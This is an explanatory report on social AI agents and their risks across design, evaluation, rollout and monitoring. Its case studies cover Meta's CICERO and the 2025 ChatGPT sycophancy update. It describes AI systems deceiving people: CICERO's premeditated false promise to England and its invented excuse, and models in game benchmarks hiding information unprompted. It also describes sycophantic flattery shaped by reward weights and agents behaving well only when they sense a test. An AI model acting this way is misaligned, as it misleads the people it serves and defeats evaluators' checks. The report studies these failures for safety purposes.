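# Risks from social AI agents in design, evaluation, rollout and monitoring

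## What social AI agents are and the four stages at which they can go wrong

A social AI agent, or social agent, is an AI system that pursues a task by interacting with people or other AI agents, mostly in language. The task may be to sell a sofa, settle a complaint, change a voter's mind or keep somebody company. Most current social agents run on a large language model, a program that produces text using patterns from a very large body of writing. A social agent's work is to affect what others believe and choose. It succeeds when someone else replies, agrees, pays or comes back, whereas a coding tool succeeds when the program runs.

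Companion chatbots, which offer a friend, partner or fictional character for ongoing personal conversations, are a familiar example of social AI agents. Companion apps have attracted tens of millions of users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by a large international group of experts. Some people use ordinary chatbots in the same way. In a February 2026 survey of US adults, 4% reported using chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

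Other agents negotiate. In *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic opened a classified-ads marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office, and for one week its Claude models bought, sold and haggled on their behalf. A third everyday kind of agent posts in public. It reads a forum or social network, writes comments and answers replies, and other users may well take it for a person.

### From language model to social agent

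Developers begin with pre-training, in which they expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues, and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. The base model is not specialised for any task, so it can continue a sermon or a sales pitch equally well. It also learns people's errors from their writing, such as the common but false belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

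Fine-tuning narrows this range. The developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, written by people or existing models, until it responds like an assistant. Reinforcement learning comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write several responses, rates each one, and adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of response more likely and poorly rated kinds less likely. The ratings come from reward signals, which are separate scores for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users.

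The weight of each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. In the simplest case, the total reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is a score and each w is its weight. In an invented example with two signals, correctness and user approval, a reply that corrects the user scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 1.0. With weights of 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on approval, the correction earns 0.88 and the flattery 0.68, so training favours the correction. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the totals become 0.64 and 0.84, and the same procedure trains the model to flatter without anyone intending it.

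There is good evidence that user approval leans this way. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was set up either to flatter them or not. People who got the flattering version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. Thumbs-up ratings are therefore likely to favour flattering answers. The researchers measured ratings and intentions straight after one conversation, so the experiment cannot show what happened to the relationships.

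A developer turns the trained model into a social agent by adding standing instructions (who the agent is and what it should achieve), a memory that carries facts from one conversation to the next, and tools such as web search or the ability to post and send messages. A persona or a bargaining goal may take only a few paragraphs of instructions. Often one company trains the model and another builds the product, so the second company did not choose the reward signals that affect how its agent behaves.

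### Deception, manipulation, bias and sycophancy

Imagine an agent that sells a second-hand bicycle for its owner. It can go wrong in four ways that are easy to confuse.

It might write to every buyer that a rival has offered 90 dollars when there is no rival. This is deception, which Park, Goldstein and colleagues define in *AI deception* (2024) as systematically causing other people or agents to believe false things in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. In a similar real case, researchers at Meta trained a system to bargain with people over a set of items, and it learned to feign interest in items it had no use for so that it could later give them up as if making a concession (described in the paper's 2023 preprint).

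Park and colleagues define deception without making any claim about intent. A human deceiver wants the listener to believe something and knows that it is false, but whether an AI system literally wants or believes anything is an open question. Park and colleagues instead look for a regular pattern of behaviour that leaves people with false beliefs, and ask whether the pattern can be explained as a way to achieve some other result, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. An examiner can check this by repeatedly comparing what an agent wrote with the facts.

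Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, turn much the same idea into a formal test. A sender emits a signal, and a receiver forms a belief from it and acts on that belief. The signal is deceptive if the action brings the sender an actual or potential gain, the action is reasonable given the receiver's belief, and that belief differs from the sender's. The last condition requires the sender to have a belief, which the functional approach was supposed to avoid, so Park and colleagues' version is easier to apply.

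Neither definition covers plain error. A chatbot that makes up a court case because it lacks the knowledge is "hallucinating", and the usual fix is better data or a more capable model. In a single transcript, this can look identical to the behavior the definitions cover, so it takes several transcripts to see whether the falsehoods consistently serve the agent's task.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which concerns agents that act on other agents, treats influence as strategic and deliberate. On this account, deception requires skills such as identifying what the target cannot verify and keeping a false story consistent. Whether deception is strategic matters for testing, because an agent that deceives from trained habit will probably also do so in a test, but an agent that can plan might behave well whenever it believes it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

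Suppose the bicycle agent works out from a buyer's messages that she panics under time pressure, so it sets a two-minute deadline that it intends to keep. This is manipulation even though the agent says nothing false, because manipulation means steering someone's choices by means that bypass or exploit their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the other person can weigh. The paper classes deception as a special case of manipulation and distinguishes both from coercion, which takes options away. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence in practice.

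Manipulation is also hard to measure. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, in which the company's Gemini 3 Pro model argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. The frequency of manipulative techniques in the model's messages did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Counting these techniques in transcripts is therefore a poor guide to their effect, and a test without human participants can only count them. The stakes in these studies were kept low for ethical reasons, so the size of the effects in a real sale or election remains uncertain.

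An agent is biased if it systematically favours a group of people or an option more than the merits justify. The bicycle agent is biased if it opens at a higher price with buyers whose names sound foreign. It can do this without lying to or pressuring anyone, and no single buyer could notice, because the pattern appears only when someone compares many sales. An agent's own explanations are a poor guide to whether it is biased. In one experiment in Park and colleagues' preprint, a model asked to predict who had committed a crime gave an elaborate justification for its choice of suspect, but measurements showed that the suspect's race had driven the choice.

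Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or of the user's interests. It harms the agent's own client. For example, the owner says the bicycle must be worth 400 dollars, and the agent agrees, although similar ones sell for 150. An agent can be sycophantic without making a factual mistake. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines the fault as agreement that displaces independent judgement, and exempts politeness, warmth and honest agreement. A sycophantic agent can even contradict the user. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did nothing wrong and acted rightly for themselves, which is the comfort they were hoping for.

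This kind of reassurance is common. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had voted that all of these posters had, but on average the models told them they had not in 51% of cases. The comparison relies on the moral opinions of one online community with largely American norms, but a difference in taste is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

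The categories overlap. Flattery that leaves a person with a false belief meets Park and colleagues' definition of deception, and they list it as an example. The categories are still worth separating because they require different methods of detection. A fact-check can expose the invented rival bid, but it will miss the deadline, the price gap between buyers and much of the flattery.

### Four stages and their remedies

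*A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou et al., 2024) reviews experiments in which agents bargain, bluff and form alliances. Its broader impact statement lists deception, manipulation, bias, impersonation and the erosion of trust among the dangers of such agents. Scale makes these dangers worse, since a single flawed agent can quickly spread misinformation across platforms. The statement divides the work on an agent into four stages, which are design, evaluation, rollout and monitoring.

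| Stage | Risk | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Poorly designed algorithms give the agent harmful tendencies | Better training towards safe and moral conduct; small add-on models that regulate the agent's actions |
| Evaluation | An agent with harmful conduct goes into use | Tests across diverse games; agents that behave badly go no further |
| Rollout (deployment) | Large-scale release causes harm that smaller tests did not reveal | Release first in small, low-risk settings, then expand gradually while watching for anomalies |
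| Monitoring (supervision) | Harmful conduct continues unnoticed | Automated real-time monitoring that gives human supervisors early warnings |

The statement spells out the risks at design and rollout, and leaves those at evaluation and monitoring to be inferred from the remedies.

The scheme and its remedies are proposals, and Feng and colleagues offer no experiment or incident to show that any of the remedies works. Their own survey also gives a reason for caution about one remedy, since the classic games may be in models' training data. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) identifies another weakness at evaluation. Developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will interact in use, and errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound across a network. The scheme is still useful for asking where something went wrong, provided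 that readers don't treat the stages as a strict sequence.

Live products go through the stages repeatedly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within about a year of its launch in May 2024. Each update involved new post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning described above), which returned the product to the design stage while hundreds of millions of people were using it. Companies can also use thumbs-up ratings from one version as a reward signal for the next, so a distortion introduced during monitoring can become a design fault in the next version.

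An offline evaluation tests a model on prepared prompts or scenarios before real users try it. OpenAI's offline evaluations cover mathematics, coding and personality, among other things, and the company treats the results as a proxy for usefulness. In an A/B test, the developer gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions, such as ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use, with everyone else's. Given what Cheng and colleagues found, a flattering model may do well on all of these measures.

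A staged rollout also starts with few users, but its purpose is to limit damage. The developer releases to a small or low-risk group and widens access only if no trouble appears. Rollback means replacing a released version with the earlier one. It stops further harm from the new version but cannot take back advice that people have already acted on. Monitoring means watching an agent's conduct after release through automated classifiers (programs that sort messages into categories), user reports or human review. Classifiers find the kinds of trouble their builders anticipated. User reports can reveal unexpected problems, but they depend on people noticing them, and people who are being deceived or flattered often don't.

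Of the eight cases, Meta's CICERO, which plays the board game Diplomacy, concerns design and evaluation because its makers tried to train it to be honest and then had to judge whether they had succeeded. The ChatGPT update of April 2025 involves all four stages, from a reward signal to a rollback. The experiments on hidden bias and the UK test of July 2026, in which an agent used fake identities on a real person, concern evaluation. OpenClaw and Moltbook concern rollout because these agents reached the public without a staged release. The Zurich experiment on Reddit, in which researchers placed persuasive AI accounts among people who did not know about them, also concerns rollout. Character.AI's companion chatbots, whose users include teenagers, raise questions about design, rollout and monitoring. The last case, OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring of live conversations, concerns the problems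 a developer can still catch once an agent is in use.

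## CICERO, a game-playing negotiator trained to be honest

CICERO is an AI system that Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented it as the first AI agent to reach human level at the game. Its developers also tried to make it honest, but other researchers soon disputed whether they had succeeded. CICERO is now outdated, since ordinary language models can play the full game without special training. It is still worth studying because Meta published its design and game transcripts, so outsiders could check the claim of honesty against what CICERO wrote and did.

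In Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 "supply centres" on a map. A player who captures 18 of them wins. Each turn, players first talk privately, one to one, and then all reveal their moves at the same time. Units can support each other's attacks, including those of another player, so almost everyone needs allies. However, only one player can win outright, and Meta AI warns in its introduction to the game that agreements are not binding and that players can misrepresent their plans.

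### How the system worked

CICERO had a planner that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages. The language model was small by today's standards, with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Meta trained it on internet text and then on about 40,000 online Diplomacy games that included conversation.

The planner started by predicting what every player would do, given the board and the talks so far. Pure imitation of past human games made an agent gullible. Meta AI (2022) gives the example of an opponent who thanks the agent for agreeing to leave Paris when it has agreed to no such thing. In the training games such messages usually followed a real agreement, so an imitating agent might move out, even if this was a blunder. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore had the planner assume that each player i maximises

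U = u(π) − λ · D(π, τ)

Here π is the player's policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and u(π) is the player's expected result from it. The policy τ is what a human would probably do after the same conversation, and D measures how far π departs from τ. The larger λ is, the closer the prediction stays to τ and the less it depends on the player's self-interest.

CICERO then chose its own best move. It also picked the move that would help it most from among those the player it was writing to might plausibly make. These planned moves formed an "intent", and the language model wrote several candidate messages to fit it. For instance, if CICERO was playing France and planned to enter Burgundy with English help, it might ask England for support there.

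Finally, filters removed bad candidate messages. One, a group of 16 classifiers, caught 83% of nonsense messages in a small test. Another removed messages that did not fit the intent, and a third removed messages that would worsen CICERO's prospects, for example by revealing an attack to its target.

Meta built honesty into CICERO at several points. To teach the language model how words relate to moves, the researchers used another model to label old human messages with the moves they referred to. They trained this labelling model only on situations in which an automated lie detector classified the player as truthful. During play, CICERO based its messages on the move it actually planned to make that turn, and the intent filter provided a further check. Diplomacy experts examined unfiltered messages in 126 game situations and found 93% consistent with the plan. The filter had a recall of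 65% in its own test, so it missed about a third of the messages it should have caught.

CICERO played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The researchers did not tell opponents during the games that they were facing a machine, and no messages suggested that anyone had noticed. Turns allowed only five minutes for negotiation, which probably favoured the computer, according to a commentary in Communications of the ACM.

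### How an accurate message became a false promise

The honesty controls tied each message to the plan CICERO had when it sent that message. But CICERO recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version. A promise that was accurate when CICERO sent it could therefore become false a few minutes later, in the same turn. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that CICERO could also keep talking to the same player without mentioning the change.

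One part of the planner did pull CICERO back towards what it had said. When choosing its own move a, it maximised

u(a) + λ · log τ(a), with λ = 0.003

where τ(a) is the probability that a human would make that move after the same conversation. Suppose that after promising peace, humans keep the promise 95% of the time and attack 5% of the time (these figures are invented). Attacking then carries a penalty of 0.003 × ln(0.95/0.05), or about 0.009. If u is a player's expected share of the points, CICERO will attack as soon as this looks better by about one percentage point. Bakhtin and colleagues set λ lower for CICERO's own moves than for its predictions of other players, to give it room to depart from human habit when the habitual move was poor.

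A human player might still keep the promise because betrayal would lose them an ally later. CICERO didn't consider this, because it considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves. Adam Lerer, a member of the team, gave a similar reason for abandoning deliberate deception: CICERO was bad at judging how much a particular lie would damage later cooperation. The same weakness made it underestimate the harm of breaking a promise.

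The filter for harmful messages tended to block accurate statements about an attack when they would have warned the victim, while letting friendly statements through. A player could therefore get a misleading picture from messages that were all accurate. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the writer Gwern, who concluded that honesty is "a system-level property, not a part-level property".

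Park and colleagues searched the released transcripts for deception and describe several cases in *AI Deception*. In the best known, CICERO played France and two humans played Germany and England. The exchange went as follows:

1. CICERO discussed an invasion of the North Sea with Germany and agreed on a plan that would hurt England.
2. It then wrote to England and promised support if anyone invaded the North Sea.
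3. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that England was counting on French support, and that Germany should move in.

CICERO won this game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up, according to Park and colleagues' summary of their work.

They call the deception premeditated. CICERO had already planned the attack with Germany when it made its promise to England, so they argue that it did not simply change its mind later. The third message strengthens their case because it describes England's false belief as part of the opportunity.

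*We need to talk about Cicero*, a later LessWrong essay, considers another reading but rejects it as absurd. CICERO might have planned to attack England, switched to supporting England just before writing the promise, and then switched back, so that each message matched its plan at the time. The promise may also never have matched the plan and simply got past the imperfect intent filter. The transcript alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but a record of CICERO's plan at the time of the second message could. England would have been no better off under any of them, and Park and colleagues' definition of deception does not depend on which is right. But the definition does require a regular pattern, and a few exchanges picked from the transcripts cannot show how common the behaviour was.

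Another falsehood shows how narrow the honesty controls were. After a technical failure took CICERO offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The controls compared messages with planned moves, so they could not catch a false claim unrelated to those moves. The language model had learned from human players and produced the sort of excuse a human might give.

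### Changed plans, bluffing and the 2024 measurements

In a Reddit question-and-answer session in December 2022, Meta's team, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that CICERO "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, added that it only ever "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

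This is a fair description of what the designers intended. But the published paper also described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and a partner cares whether the promised move happens. Meta had tested whether CICERO's messages matched its plan when it wrote them, but had not published how many promises it kept. So the evaluation had a gap, as did the design.

Some people think the dispute is misplaced because bluffing is part of Diplomacy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Diplomacy AI* compared CICERO to a computer opponent in the video game *Civilization* that attacks despite a peace treaty, and argued that such behaviour hardly generalises even to other versions of Diplomacy. Park and his co-authors responded to this kind of argument in The Conversation that capabilities developed for games can still contribute to deceptive products.

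The objection is right about blame, since Diplomacy players accept the risk of betrayal. The direct danger was also small because CICERO could only play Diplomacy. But the same design problem can arise outside the game. A purchasing agent could mislead a supplier in the same way if it promised an order and then replanned when a cheaper offer arrived, even if every message was accurate when sent.

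*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often CICERO broke its promises. The researchers ran 24 games in which two to four humans played against copies of CICERO, and told the humans beforehand that they would face a bot. Players entered their planned moves before the talks began. A program then translated messages into moves and compared them with the final orders. The researchers counted a broken commitment when a player promised a move and did not make it. They counted persuasion when a player made a move that someone else had suggested and the player had not originally planned.

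| Measure | CICERO to humans | Humans to humans | Humans to CICERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% | not measured |

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, yet it broke commitments to humans about half as often as humans did to each other and was about half as persuasive as they were. People still suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. They correctly identified only five of the lies that other humans told them, so their suspicions were unreliable. Humans labeled about 5% of their own messages to CICERO as lies, and 2% of their messages to each other. CICERO could not label its own messages, so it has no comparable figure.

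The result for broken commitments is weaker than it looks. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about half of the cases their program flagged were real, and the program missed 29% of the real ones. It flagged 53 messages from CICERO to humans, so a modest difference in error rates could change the comparison. The program also could not detect a betrayed alliance if the players had never mentioned a specific move. Still, there is no evidence in the data that CICERO was more treacherous than the people it played, and Park and colleagues' description of it as "an expert liar" is overstated.

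CICERO probably won mainly through tactics, not deception. In 180 further games, Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of CICERO play each other with different abilities to communicate. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Playing as France instead of an average power added 2.8. Communication may matter more against humans.

### Games as a screening test

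Feng and colleagues' remedy for the evaluation stage was to test agents across diverse games. Games suit this purpose because the examiner knows the truth, such as which players in the hidden-role game Avalon are secretly on the opposing side. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) uses this knowledge to measure exactly how well language models detect deception. Games are also easy to repeat. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) rates models using 14,000 games of a simplified version of Mafia, with separate scores for deceiving others, detecting deception and disclosing information.

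Evaluators have to score the right behaviour, though. CICERO would have scored very well on a test that measured only its game results. Finding its broken promises required comparing its messages with its moves.

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose language models play Diplomacy using a text version of the board. Each model played France, mostly against a small open model. To measure how reliably the models kept their promises, they analysed eight games for each of four models. One instance of GPT-4o identified the promises France made, and another judged whether its next orders kept them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%, with Qwen3 and Mistral Small in between. All four broke most of their promises to join an attack or support another player's unit, but kept most of their promises to stay neutral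 or not to attack.

These rates cannot be compared with CICERO's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages. Some of the broken promises may also have been mistakes rather than deception. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid across the wider benchmark. Support orders are particularly easy to get wrong, and Mistral Small's success with them rose by 18% under better instructions.

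*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) avoids much of this difficulty by using simpler games. Nine leading models publicly announce a move and then choose one. Because the payoffs for every combination of moves are known, the researchers can list every opportunity to break a promise and see who gains when a model takes it. They also check the models' written reasoning for signs that the models knew they were deceiving others.

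*Four Bridges* (2026), the most recent of these tests, found high rates of deception in models that were never told to deceive. Eight models played a game in which one agent had private information and could either reveal it or deny having it. Every model deceived, at rates from 6% to 100%, with an average of 73%. When the other agents knew that one agent had the information, but not which one, deception fell in six models and remained high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6.

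It is much less certain whether such numbers predict conduct outside a game. *Four Bridges* argues that they should, because models probably acquire their dispositions in training and may show them wherever the incentives are similar. Many real agents also have a goal and information that the other side lacks. Methods developed in other settings to make models more honest also worked in this game, which partly supports the argument. The argument is reasonable, but applying it to real deployments is still a prediction. Duffy and colleagues did not test their models with real people either.

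A model's conduct in games is probably only loosely connected to its conduct elsewhere. A model that lies in a game may simply be playing by the rules, and the same model might be honest with a customer. A model could also behave well in a game because it recognizes that it is being evaluated, so a good score is weak evidence of safety. The experiments on bias and the UK test of July 2026, both described later, also show that conduct can change with the size of a group and that an agent can deceive a real person during what was meant to be a test.

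A model's instructions also affect how it behaves. Duffy and colleagues cut the share of Mistral Small's orders that left a unit in place from 59% to 24% just by rewriting the prompt in more aggressive language. Earlier work cited in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) found that prompts could turn a cooperative negotiator into an adversarial one without retraining. A test result therefore applies to a model with a particular set of instructions, and a company that writes new instructions for its product would need to test again.

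Even success in one game may be weak evidence of success in another. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that training models on whether they won clearly improved their results in some hidden-role games but produced weak, erratic gains in others. That study concerns skill, and honesty might carry over better, but the finding is a reason to use several kinds of game. Comparing messages with recorded moves is also safer than relying on another model's judgment of who is lying. According to the studies reviewed in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models built for step-by-step reasoning are often better at producing deception than at detecting it.

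Feng and colleagues' rule that badly behaved agents should go no further also needs a threshold. If a single deception were enough to fail, all eight models in *Four Bridges* would have failed. A more lenient threshold would need evidence that models which deceive more often in games also do so in real negotiations. Researchers could test this by measuring the same models, with the same instructions, in both settings. Until they do, they would do better to use games to find specific faults, such as breaking promises when plans change, than to certify that an agent is honest.

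## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: flattery that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users complained that it praised almost anything, and four days later OpenAI began withdrawing it. OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before release, and it relied heavily on whether users liked the answers. CICERO's evaluators could compare its promises with its moves, but a conversation about a marriage or a business plan leaves no similar record to check the answers against.

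Some of the flattery was absurd. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, cited a Reddit post by someone who had pitched ChatGPT a business selling "shit on a stick". According to the post, the chatbot called the idea genius and recommended investing $30,000. Other effects were more worrying. OpenAI wrote on 2 May 2025 that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

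### How the training came to favour flattery

OpenAI tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong with an answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

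As in the earlier example of two weighted signals, a shift in the weights alone can make flattery win. A second invented example shows where the tipping point lies. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

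candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The totals are equal when w is one third. Once approval carries more weight than that, training favours the flattering reply.

Because of this threshold, changes that look harmless separately can also do damage together. Suppose approval starts with a weight of 0.2 and two changes each add 0.1. Either change alone brings the weight to 0.3, and the candid reply still scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69. Both changes together bring it to 0.4, and the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. A developer who tested each change separately would have seen the candid reply score higher both times. OpenAI's account does not include the real weights, so outsiders cannot tell how close earlier versions were to such a threshold.

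ChatGPT's memory, which carries facts over from a user's earlier conversations, may have made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up immediately and lose money on the plan a year later, but the training data will include only the thumbs-up.

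### Four checks before release

OpenAI put the combined model through its usual review, which had four parts.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it came across | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
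| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The company also had tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

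The safety evaluations also focused mostly on what a malicious user could do with the model, so they tended to miss the harm a sycophantic model can do to a well-meaning user who wants advice.

OpenAI then had to weigh a few testers' doubts against good scores and a successful trial. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clearly testers warned about the update. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about a version known internally as HH for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, according to the text reprinted by Khaleej Times. HH stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers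 and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management went ahead to prioritise engagement.

If the employees are right, expert testers caught the problem and managers overruled them. According to OpenAI, the testers noticed a symptom but did not identify the cause. In both accounts, only the check that relied on people's impressions found any trouble, and the company gave it less weight than the numbers.

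### Two days to release, four days to withdraw

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days watching early usage and reading feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. This change required no retraining, so it quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began a full rollback to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

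Monitoring therefore worked fairly well, in that OpenAI noticed a fault its tests had missed and removed it within days. But the rollout offered little protection, because the two days of monitoring that OpenAI describes began after the update had reached everyone.

The rollback also had a limited effect. The Decoder reports that it returned users to the March version, which had its own problems with sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, OpenAI's leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

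OpenAI's quick response helped. When the company withdrew older models at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that even people without delusions can form strong bonds with a model, and that companies should give several months' notice before removing one unless there is a risk of catastrophe. A developer that discovers a harmful personality late may therefore have to choose between leaving it in use and upsetting people who rely on it.

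### What a small trial can miss

The A/B test had two weaknesses, and a larger trial would have fixed only one of them.

Rare harms can escape a small trial by chance. Suppose a new version seriously harms 1 user in 10,000. The probability that a trial with n users contains no such case is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If a harm affects one in 10,000 users, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 37% chance of missing it entirely. With 30,000 users, the chance is about 5%. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a harm at this rate would affect about 50,000 of them.

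These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the developer would recognise a single case. An A/B test compares averages, and one person in distress barely changes an average. That person may even rate the chatbot highly if it has been confirming a delusion.

A proper staged rollout would help here. If OpenAI had released the update to 1% of its users and waited, a harm of this size would have produced about 500 cases among 5 million people. That could be enough for a pattern to appear in complaints, and the other 99% of users would not have been exposed. OpenAI would have to wait long enough for the harm to develop, because a damaged friendship may take weeks to show up, even though obvious flattery shows up in a day.

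The other weakness is that a trial that counts approval as success will favour a flattering model however many people take part. Suppose 60% of users approve of a flattering version and 55% approve of a candid one. The margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points with 1,000 users in each group, and about 0.4 points with 100,000. The larger trial makes the developer more certain that more people approve of the flattering version, but it doesn't measure whether that version gives good advice.

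*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured how far approval and accuracy can diverge. Naveed and Fain used different instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one that put accuracy first, one with no special instructions, and two that were mildly or strongly sycophantic. They then repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. Under this pressure, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

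About 400 people then used these versions, half to discuss political questions and half to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, including the one that had abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version. An A/B test based on these ratings would have rejected the most reliable of the four models.

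The study found no significant differences in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their finished emails. With only about 50 people per version in each task, it could easily have missed small differences. The results also suggest that sycophancy does little damage when the user is writing a simple complaint about headphones, and the harm probably depends on what people ask about.

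### What sycophantic advice does to people

The strongest evidence of harm concerns personal conflicts. The full version of the study by Cheng and colleagues, published in Science in March 2026, includes three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, described earlier, participants had live chats about real conflicts.

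| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the reply | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying its supposed source | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

The figures compare people who got a sycophantic reply with those who got a critical one. The effects were smaller in the live chats, probably because people have firmer views about their own quarrels than about imagined ones. They were about one point on a seven-point scale for belief in being right and half a point for willingness to make amends. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

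Cheng and colleagues also found that replacing a warm, humanlike tone with a neutral one did not reduce the effect on people's judgement. Participants who thought a reply came from an AI system trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Telling users they are talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them from flattery.

The design's main weakness is that it had no neutral condition. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so they compared endorsement with disapproval. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from the good effects of criticism rather than the bad effects of flattery.

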